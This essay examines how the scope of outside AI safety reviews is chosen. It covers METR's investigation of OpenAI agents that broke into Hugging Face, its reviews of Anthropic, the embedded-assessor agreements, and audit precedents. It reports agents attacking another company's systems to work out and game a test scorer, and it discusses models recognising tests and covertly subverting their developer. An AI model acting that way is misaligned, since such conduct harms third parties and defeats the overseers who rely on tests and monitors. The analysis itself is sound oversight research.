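Three people working eight-hour days for six days have 144 hours in total. Even if they had only read transcripts, they would have had less than seven minutes for each, and the transcripts were extremely long. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable".

OpenAI did not pay for the investigation but provided free credits for its models. METR estimates that the researchers used about $400,000 worth. That comes to roughly $300 per transcript, though some of the credits went to experiments and sorting the messages. The estimate does not include the researchers' time.

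The researchers dealt with the unreliable readers partly by claiming less. For example, the AI classifier that sorted the messages was especially bad at telling two categories apart, so they merged the two, which made the count less informative but more likely to be right. They also say that the times in their charts are reconstructed and may be slightly off, and that they don't know why so many agents stopped early on July 12.

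Other gaps were harder to work around. The data lacked a small part of the communication and activity connected with the attack. Agents had also used other message boards, although much less. Some of the records had been altered.

#### What the investigation left out

Five matters were out of scope:

- earlier incidents that happened while OpenAI was training its models
- the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure
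- the way OpenAI carried out its internal investigation
- the fixes that OpenAI planned
- the accuracy of OpenAI's own report on the attack, and of a talk it gave at Black Hat, a security conference

The review left out much of what a regulator or customer would want to know. Without the earlier incidents, the researchers could not establish whether the attack was part of a pattern or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Because the planned fixes were also excluded, they could not determine whether OpenAI's safeguards now work. METR itself estimated that six days would have been too short to investigate the causes fully, even without these exclusions.

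The report doesn't check OpenAI's account, so nobody should cite it as confirmation. The two also aren't fully independent, because OpenAI wrote its report partly with the help of the outside investigation. Where they agree, the agreement may come from a single source.

#### Two findings and their limits

METR counts 533 agents that were active on the message board while the attack was gathering pace, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. This is strong evidence that agents which saw the board at that point would usually take part, because the researchers had transcripts of what the agents did, and the proportion is so high that modest errors by the AIs that read them would hardly change it.

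The researchers analysed only agents that had used the message board at some point, so their figure is not the rate at which OpenAI's agents attack other companies. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents or 1.4% of 50,000, but those percentages are no better as general rates, because most of the agents may never have seen the board and so never had the choice. Many of those that did see it had been given tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted route. The finding can't be generalised to a customer's agent working alone on a task it can finish.

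In the second finding, METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The agents' reasoning supports this, and so does how they spent their time, since the attack grew out of a larger effort to get past the scorer. Because the two kinds of evidence agree, the conclusion seems sound as an account of what these agents were trying to do that week.

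The agents' apparent aim, a better score, is only part of an explanation for the attack. It doesn't explain why training had produced agents that would break into another company's systems to get one, or show what they would have done if the scorer had been easy to understand. A model's words can also mislead reviewers about its motives, as Anthropic learned from its own incidents. METR writes that the attack "seemed" to have this motive, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

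OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, which created a smaller limit. The researchers' private report quoted the agents' reasoning verbatim more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed thirty such quotations in the public version, so the rest are missing or paraphrased. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers are less able to judge the agents' tone and intent for themselves, but they can still follow how the researchers reached most of their findings.

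### Three reviews of Anthropic

METR published three pieces of work on Anthropic in October and November 2026. They differ widely in what METR could see and what it could print, so comparing them helps distinguish limits on access from limits on publication.

#### A review of the document alone

The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on October 20 and assessed one section of the risk report that Anthropic had written in August. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

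A reviewer with only the document can test whether its argument holds together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, for instance, that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, meaning a hidden tendency to act against people's intentions in most situations. It supports this with four claims:

1. Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such a misalignment is unlikely.
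2. Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
3. It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced one.
4. Anthropic's assessment of the models' alignment makes one unlikely.

Two claims of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" might add up to "very unlikely" if they rest on separate evidence, but if they share a weakness, the four together may be little better than one. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the section's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, that could undermine the fourth claim and perhaps the first.

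A review of the document alone can show that an argument is bad. It can also show that an argument would be good if the evidence is as described, but the conclusion has to state that condition. To find out how often the models recognise tests, a reviewer would need to run the models or see Anthropic's results.

#### A review with access to the data

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers another section of the same risk report, on the danger that AI will automate research and development. This time Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. The reviewers agree that catastrophic risk from the models covered, those of July 15, was low. They also think it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

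The two judgments are compatible, because a warning should come before the danger. "Plausible" is still a cautious word for reviewers who had seen so much. Access can settle whether a company is describing its data correctly, but it helps less when the data themselves are ambiguous.

The extra access produced one finding that readers of the public document could not have reached. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A reviewer needs another source for the true figure to see that a document understates it. The October reviewers, who were working on a different section, had no such source.

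The conclusion about risk also covers only the July 15 models. Anthropic has since trained more capable models that it has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes two of them, codenamed Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between August and October. METR published its finding of low risk after both models existed, but the finding doesn't apply to either. Someone who read it in November as a verdict on Anthropic's current models would be mistaken, because nobody had done that review.

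#### An assessment that readers can't check

METR published the third piece on the same day. From August 12 to October 29, its staff had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They had data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and they interviewed employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but considers that number very uncertain. It is much more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

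Part of the result depends on which models METR counted. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its model Haiku 5.5. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR estimated 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which it says is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, someone could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The decision to include internal models therefore affects whether there is an acceleration to report.

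METR also had results from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, in which employees estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. A reviewer with extensive access will collect a lot of material like this, and has to prioritize evidence as well as hazards.

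Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

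That argument is serious and may be correct. A factory inspector can describe a broken guard rail without helping anyone build a more dangerous factory, but a full account of what speeds up AI research might help a competitor build more dangerous AI. Even so, readers lose a lot without that account. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust METR's judgment more than it should. According to Infobae, both METR's researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret the evidence. When experts disagree or hesitate, others would normally examine the same data and argue about it, but here they can't.

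The problem is worst for METR's forecast. METR reported finding no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It also said that it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, so readers can't judge whether the conclusion deserves more or less confidence.

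METR names some ways the main estimate could be wrong, and readers can weigh these without the redacted evidence. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

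The table sets the three pieces of work beside the investigation at OpenAI.

| Work by METR | Evidence it had | What the company removed | What readers have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, August | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, six days on site | Many word-for-word quotations and some figures | That OpenAI supplied nearly all the relevant records |
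| Risk report, misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Nothing | That Anthropic described its own evidence correctly |
| Risk report, automated R&D section, November | The private report and extensive non-public data | Some non-public information, with the important cuts described | That METR read the non-public data correctly |
| Speed of AI research, November | About 11 weeks of internal data and interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most useful | The same, for most of the key evidence |

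Nobody removed anything from the October review, but it also had the least evidence behind it of the four reviews, so there was less to remove. The lack of redactions therefore doesn't necessarily make it the most open. It is reassuring about the text METR wrote, but readers can't infer from it what METR never saw.

The assessment of research speed probably had the best evidence of the four, and its central estimate may well be the most reliable one from anyone outside Anthropic. Readers who trust METR should give that estimate a lot of weight, but the 11 weeks of access add almost nothing for those who don't. A second reviewer with the same access would help sceptical readers more than a longer public report would. If two teams separately reached the same estimate, those readers would have some reason to believe it, even with every figure redacted.

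### Audits that must reach a conclusion on every obligation

In each of these reviews, METR could limit itself to the questions it had agreed to answer. Auditors of large online platforms in the EU can't do that. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense.

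The law sets the scope of the audit, which must cover the platform's compliance with every obligation that applies to it under the relevant chapter and with any commitments it has made under EU codes of conduct. For each obligation and commitment, the auditor must reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with reasonable assurance. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor must also recommend how to fix any failures to comply, and the platform then has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it won't.

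A platform therefore can't get a clean report by asking for an audit of October alone. It also can't steer the auditor towards the obligations it meets best. If its complaints system is poor, the report will still cover it.

An audit can cover every obligation without examining every hazard. One obligation is to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that a platform's service creates, from the spread of illegal content to effects on elections and on children. The auditor reaches one conclusion on whether the platform did this properly, and that conclusion may stand for hundreds of separate hazards. Another obligation concerns the handling of notices about illegal content. A large platform receives too many notices for the auditor to check them all, so the auditor tests a sample. The audit therefore addresses every obligation, but the auditor still has to choose what to examine within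 each one, as other reviewers do.

Auditors who have a duty to reach a conclusion may still lack the evidence for one, and Article 37 allows for this. If they can't audit some element, or can't reach an opinion, the report must explain the circumstances and the reasons. A disclaimer in a financial audit follows the same idea. The exception is necessary because an auditor who had to choose between "positive" and "negative" without evidence would be guessing.

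Some auditors also gave no conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. The Commission had opened formal proceedings against several platforms by the time the first audits came out in late 2024. The auditors' caution is understandable, because the Commission can demand evidence that an auditor never sees, and a firm that had declared a platform compliant could look foolish a few months later.

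But the result is perverse for anyone who relies on the audit. The Commission tends to open proceedings where it suspects the most serious breaches, so the audit has no conclusion on the obligations that matter most. If an auditor reaches positive conclusions on 36 of a platform's 40 obligations and declines to conclude on the other four, the platform can truthfully announce that every conclusion in its audit was positive. The auditor could have avoided this by reporting the facts on those four without a verdict, as in agreed-upon procedures. Readers would then have some information about them, and the Commission would still decide the legal question.

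The Article 37 format could still improve AI incident reviews with little extra work, because a listed question with no answer is much harder to overlook than a question that never appears. The report on the Hugging Face attack discloses what was out of scope, but only in a paragraph near the front, before many pages about what the agents did. In the Article 37 format, it would list the excluded matters alongside the seven answers. "Will the planned fixes work?" would be marked "no conclusion", with the reason that OpenAI's remediation was outside the terms of the investigation.

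## Who sets the scope, and what checks that choice?

Before a review starts, someone decides what it will examine. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set the dates, and the terms excluded its planned fixes. In other reviews, the reviewer, a regulator, or the people who drafted a law or standard set the scope.

A developer knows its own systems best, so it can direct reviewers either towards the most likely problems or away from them. Independent reviewers have less reason to avoid embarrassing subjects, but they can't ask about a system they have never heard of. A regulator may be able to demand answers, though its officials can have political reasons to favor some questions. A fixed list, such as the obligations that auditors must cover under the Digital Services Act, is hard for a company to influence, but its drafters could include only the hazards they knew about.

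Two parties often share the choice of scope. OpenAI, for example, has described letting other laboratories use their own methods to test a particular capability of its models. The reviewer is then free to decide how to test, but only within a subject that someone has already picked.

The choice of which training runs a reviewer can examine can matter more than the choice of what to examine within them. Suppose a developer has done ten training runs, two of which produced a model that misbehaves badly. A reviewer who draws three of the ten at random has a 53% chance of including at least one bad run. If the developer instead gives her a single run and avoids the bad ones, her chance is zero, however freely she can examine that run.

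### OpenAI's four agreements

On September 12, 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four organisations. An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside the company for a time. Each organisation has its own subject and terms.

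Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, is sending six people for four months. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will assess four claims about "subversion", or a model covertly working against its developer:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
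3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

If Apollo found no problems with the third claim, that result would be only as strong as its search. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

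METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will have access to saved copies of the model from different stages, records of what the model did, and the output of OpenAI's monitors. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Outsiders can at least understand size as a criterion, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to think its largest run is the one with the least misbehaviour. But as Mother Jones points out, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's October proposal for a broad survey. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing what it will cover.

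*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which the lab Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, which are meant to catch problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce may ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

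Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is above OpenAI's management, will receive the unredacted findings, including any about these internal models.

Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models as they compute. It will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. thezvi compares this to contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but the findings will be used by the same people whose work Goodfire is examining.

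### Anthropic's agreements with METR and Accenture

Anthropic gave METR much broader access in October. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its own risk assessments after working inside the company. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR employees may not access customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture.

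Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed. The categories can still cover important evidence. METR's published November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up omitted most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

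NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier examine a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, also has the access of an employee.

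The consulting company Accenture was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, September 18, 2026) lists Accenture's tasks as testing and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment, and testing safeguards. Anthropic wrote then that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, but that many details were unsettled. By mid-October, it described its partnerships other than METR's as early, with more limited access and publication rights, so Accenture may not yet have that level of access.

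| Reviewer | Subject | Access to evidence and staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff, others on request | Two reports, with confidential information removed |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Models and records from that run | Findings, with confidential information removed |
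| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, some researchers | Released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to an employee's, with three exclusions | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
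| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | Comparable to an employee's in the September plan; details unsettled | More limited than METR's |

### The companies' reasons and the critics' objections

Both companies argue that some of their information would be dangerous in the wrong hands or valuable to a competitor. Anthropic gives computing and training data as examples of what it can't share publicly. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold material from Apollo for security, to protect intellectual property, or because providing it isn't technically feasible. These concerns are real, but they often apply to the evidence a reviewer most needs. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters (in a story carried by NDTV) that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

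Speed is another reason. The companies present outside evaluation as a way to make AI safer without slowing its development, and a six-week assessment of a single subject interferes less with a company's work than an open-ended inquiry would. A short pilot also lets both sides learn what works before they write longer contracts. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

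Critics of OpenAI's terms mostly accept that the four assessments are worth doing, but object that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR about the narrow scopes and the lack of access to OpenAI's Slack messages. She also argues that interviews help reviewers find their blind spots (NPR story carried by WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

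The restriction on interviews is the most worrying part of Apollo's terms. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An employee who wants to report that a manager buried a problem would therefore have to let the company know first. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. This second rule has some merit because people misremember and repeat rumours. Apollo is also allowed to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

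OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Those replies are less reassuring because OpenAI recently fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. thezvi writes that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration, and that the firings may discourage others from talking. Staff could become more cautious whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for the firings.

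thezvi also notices a missing subject: none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four could go well and leave that question open.

Anthropic's agreements raise more doubts about independence than about access. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 researchers published a letter about embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wrote that evaluators should not be owned or governed by the leading AI companies, have other significant business with them, or take payment that depends on the findings. Because of the joint business group, Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business.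 METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### What the White House accord requires

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Anthropic summarises the pledge on outside review as partnering with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes it in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* as agreeing to independent assessments of its safety controls. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

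The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could keep the pledge, as either developer describes it, while choosing the auditor, the questions and the staff the auditor may interview. OpenAI presents its four agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord, which is plausible. The agreements don't meet Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access, but the accord apparently requires less.

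### Three disputes over what to examine

Governments also choose subjects, and people dispute their choices for much the same reasons.

#### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board to study major cyber incidents, roughly as the National Transportation Safety Board studies crashes. He directed the board to begin with SolarWinds, in which Russian intelligence had entered government and company networks, largely through tampered software updates. When the Department of Homeland Security convened the board in early 2022, it instead assigned a review of a serious, newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software program. The board reported on Log4j that July and never reviewed SolarWinds.

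The department later explained that others had already studied SolarWinds closely. Australia's accident investigators use a similar test, which is a reasonable way to choose between cases if the other studies answered the same questions. Critics argued that a review would have examined how the attackers exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's products once they were inside. The board did review a 2023 attack in which Chinese hackers broke into US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service, and in 2024 it found Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

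We can't know whether an earlier review would have prevented the 2023 attack, which used different methods. The board might have missed the problem, or Microsoft might have ignored its advice. But the case shows that even a president's written instruction doesn't settle a review's scope if nobody enforces it. The board also couldn't compel companies to give evidence or protect its own work. In January 2025, the department dismissed the board's members while they were reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

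#### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers that use these tools to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must have them audited for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. Job applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so the low number may not mean that employers were obeying the law. When the auditors tested the city's helpline with calls about automated hiring tools, three-quarters never reached the right department.

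The auditors then rechecked the 32 companies the department had examined. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors were not a court, and some of the employers may have had a defence, but the gap is too large to blame on a few borderline cases. When a regulator waits for complaints, the public in effect decides what it examines, which works badly when people can't see the hazard.

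#### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed OpenAI's culture, which he said puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has found any of these allegations to be true.

The number may depend heavily on what the state counts, as with other tallies of AI incidents. But if the state is roughly right, outside investigators have publicly examined only a small part of the problem. The Hugging Face investigation excluded earlier incidents in training, and METR's new assessment covers one training run.

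A lawsuit changes who chooses the questions. If the case proceeds, the state can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, which an embedded assessor cannot do. A judge will settle disputes about what OpenAI must hand over. But lawyers look for evidence that bears on legal liability, and may have little interest in a technically important failure that broke no law. The parties could also settle before the public sees much of the evidence.

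### Safeguards on the choice

Several safeguards could make a bad choice of scope easier to notice or reverse, though none removes the need to choose. Most have little direct evidence behind them in AI, so the best evidence often comes from other fields.

#### Published exclusions

The simplest safeguard is for reviewers to publish what they didn't examine and who made that decision. Transluce will do this for refused requests, and Apollo for questions it couldn't assess. METR (2026) went further in its March review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR had read the unredacted report, so it could assess Anthropic's redactions by criteria such as their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons.

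There is some evidence that listing exclusions helps critics. Within a day, outsiders had used OpenAI's footnote about METR's narrower scope to compare the agreement with METR's proposal. There is less evidence that listing exclusions changes what a company does. OpenAI filled gaps in the Hugging Face data after the investigators objected in a draft, but an exclusion that appears only in the final report comes too late to prompt such a fix. Reviewers also can't list a system the company never mentioned.

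#### A register of deferred hazards

Reviewers who defer a hazard can record it in a register with the reason, the name of the person who decided, the worst outcome they think plausible, and a date to review it again. For the borrowed access token, an entry might list facts that an auditor could check: "Deferred to March 1. Token opens a test database with no personal data. Three similar reports."

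The New York audit is good evidence for keeping such records. The state's auditors could measure how much the department had missed only because they knew which 32 companies it had checked and what it had concluded. If a developer keeps no record of the hazards it set aside, nobody can check those decisions in the same way.

The hypothetical team that sets aside 90 reports a week has five spare hours. Writing each register entry in three minutes would fit in that time, but taking five minutes would require seven and a half hours. Most entries would therefore have to be short, perhaps a standard reason and one sentence. Publishing the full register would also be risky, because it would amount to a list of unfixed flaws. A developer could publish the totals and the reasons, and show the entries only to its auditors.

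#### Triggers for reopening

A deferred issue can be reopened on a set date. Other triggers might be a fifth similar report, evidence of actual harm, the release of a more capable model, or the discovery that a stated reason for deferring it was wrong. If the test database in the example later receives real customer records, the reason for deferring the complaint no longer applies. NIST's vulnerability database effectively has such a trigger, since an unscheduled flaw becomes a priority once it joins the government's list of flaws that attackers have exploited. That trigger is sensible, but it takes effect only after someone has been attacked.

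When the ATSB first investigated the 2009 ditching near Norfolk Island, it left the aircraft's flight recorders on the seabed. It reopened the case in December 2014, after the Senate committee's criticism and the Canadian review, then recovered the recorders and published a much fuller report in 2017. The reopening took a parliamentary inquiry rather than an automatic rule, and few deferred AI hazards will ever get such an inquiry. Written triggers for reopening are therefore more useful for cases that nobody is campaigning about.

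#### A right to widen the scope

Reviewers sometimes don't learn what they should have asked until after they start. The return visits in the Hugging Face investigation are probably the best evidence from any AI review for letting the scope grow during a review, though the investigators had no right to return.

The 2026 agreements differ most in how investigators can follow a lead. METR's staff at Anthropic can ask a colleague on site, unless the lead concerns one of the three excluded subjects. Transluce has to ask OpenAI, which can refuse, but Transluce will publish the refusal. This gives OpenAI some reason to agree, although a company that expects a damaging discovery may prefer bad publicity for refusing access.

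A contract could reserve part of the reviewers' time, say a fifth, for questions they choose after they arrive. In a six-week assessment, that is six working days for each person. The company couldn't veto a subject, though it could still withhold specific secrets. An unlimited right to choose questions would be unworkable for a small team with a deadline.

#### Appeal by the person who raised the hazard

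The person who reported a hazard often knows something that the screener missed. An appeal lets her add it and ask for a second opinion, preferably from someone who hasn't seen the screener's grade. The GDPR and NIST's vulnerability database offer some way to challenge a decision, but an engineer who complains to an AI developer usually has no way to do so. California's SB 53 protects a channel for certain employees to raise concerns but doesn't give them a right to have a dismissed concern reconsidered.

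Appeals could be an efficient way to find mistakes if people with serious complaints are more likely to persist. Suppose that, of the 90 reports set aside each week, nine lead to appeals and one of those nine is serious. That is five times the rate among all the reports set aside, which is one in 45. A second screener could reread the nine in just over two hours, though the team would still need six hours to investigate the serious one. Appeals might not have this higher rate if the people who appeal are merely the angriest.

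Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on the company's social networks, is a mixed precedent. It has overturned Meta's original decision in most of the cases it has decided. But it has received over a million appeals in some years and decides only a tiny fraction of them, so it needs its own rule for choosing cases. It picks difficult ones, so its record is a poor guide to how often Meta is wrong.

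#### Internal audit that reports to the board

Many large companies employ internal auditors to check their own controls. Under the profession's standards, the head of internal audit answers to the board for the substance of the work, and management must not interfere with its scope. At an AI company, such a person could examine any deferred hazard without negotiating access, and wouldn't have to leave after six weeks. Transluce can similarly take disputes over access or redactions to the board committee that will receive its full findings.

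Internal auditors can choose too narrow a scope even when they have access to the company and a route to its board, as they did at the American bank Wells Fargo. Under pressure to meet sales targets, the bank's employees had opened huge numbers of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank's independent directors reported in 2017 that internal audit had generally judged the controls on sales practices effective and had not tried to find the root cause of the misconduct. The auditors asked whether the bank was handling individual violations properly, but not why there were so many. An AI company's internal auditors could make the same mistake by checking only that staff closed each complaint on time.

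Internal audit also depends on the board wanting to know what auditors find. Board members can protect an auditor from management, but they have a duty to the company and may share management's hopes for the next product. Internal audit is therefore better at finding hazards that managers have hidden from the board than hazards the board would rather not discuss.

### Competing auditors

Another proposal is to have licensed private firms compete to check AI developers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, supports a version of this, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar one in 2023. The government would set standards for outcomes, such as a maximum acceptable level of some harm, and license firms to verify that developers meet them. The firms would decide what to test. Developers that chose to take part would get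 some protection from lawsuits.

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that this market would favour speed and low cost over safety. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers choose and pay the verifier, and they want approval quickly and cheaply.
2. Some of their customers also care more about features than safety, because much of the harm from an AI failure would fall on other people.
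3. A strict verifier therefore loses business at once, while a lax one may not face any penalty for years.
4. Verifiers will do the minimum that the government requires.

Scholl's main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and could take a package to a more compliant agency if the first one hesitated. Government certification didn't stop the agencies from giving top ratings to very risky packages. Scholl adds that penalties for bad auditing can be trivial. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a $745,000 fine.

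Supporters can reply that the government would judge verifiers by results and revoke the licences of those that failed. Competition would also give verifiers a reason to invent better tests, which matters because nobody yet knows how to measure many of the risks. Freedman argues that separating technical findings from political decisions would protect the findings. Scholl doubts this, pointing out that good evidence about vaccines hasn't kept them out of politics. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers could also penalise developers, a milder sanction than dropping them as clients.

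The threat of revoking a verifier's licence probably works well against common harms but poorly against rare ones. If a verifier approves agents that often misuse customers' passwords, complaints will soon expose it. But a verifier that overlooks a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe will most likely look competent for as long as it stays in business. Scholl's objection is therefore strongest for the hazards that worry AI safety researchers most.

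Regulators could stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier by assigning verifiers at random. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a large field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that supports this idea. One group of factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The other group had auditors who were assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and subject to spot checks. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and their factories cut pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone.

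Scholl answers that random assignment would remove the competition that was supposed to produce better tests. Losing that competition hardly mattered in Gujarat, because chemists already knew how to measure the pollution and the auditors only had to report it honestly. AI verifiers need better methods as well as honesty. A government could pay separately for research into those methods and assign the routine checks at random, though it would then have to decide which research to fund.

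Anthropic says pooled or government money should eventually fund evaluation, which would bring its arrangements closer to the Gujarat model. But even with a shared fund, a developer that picked its own evaluator could choose a lenient one.
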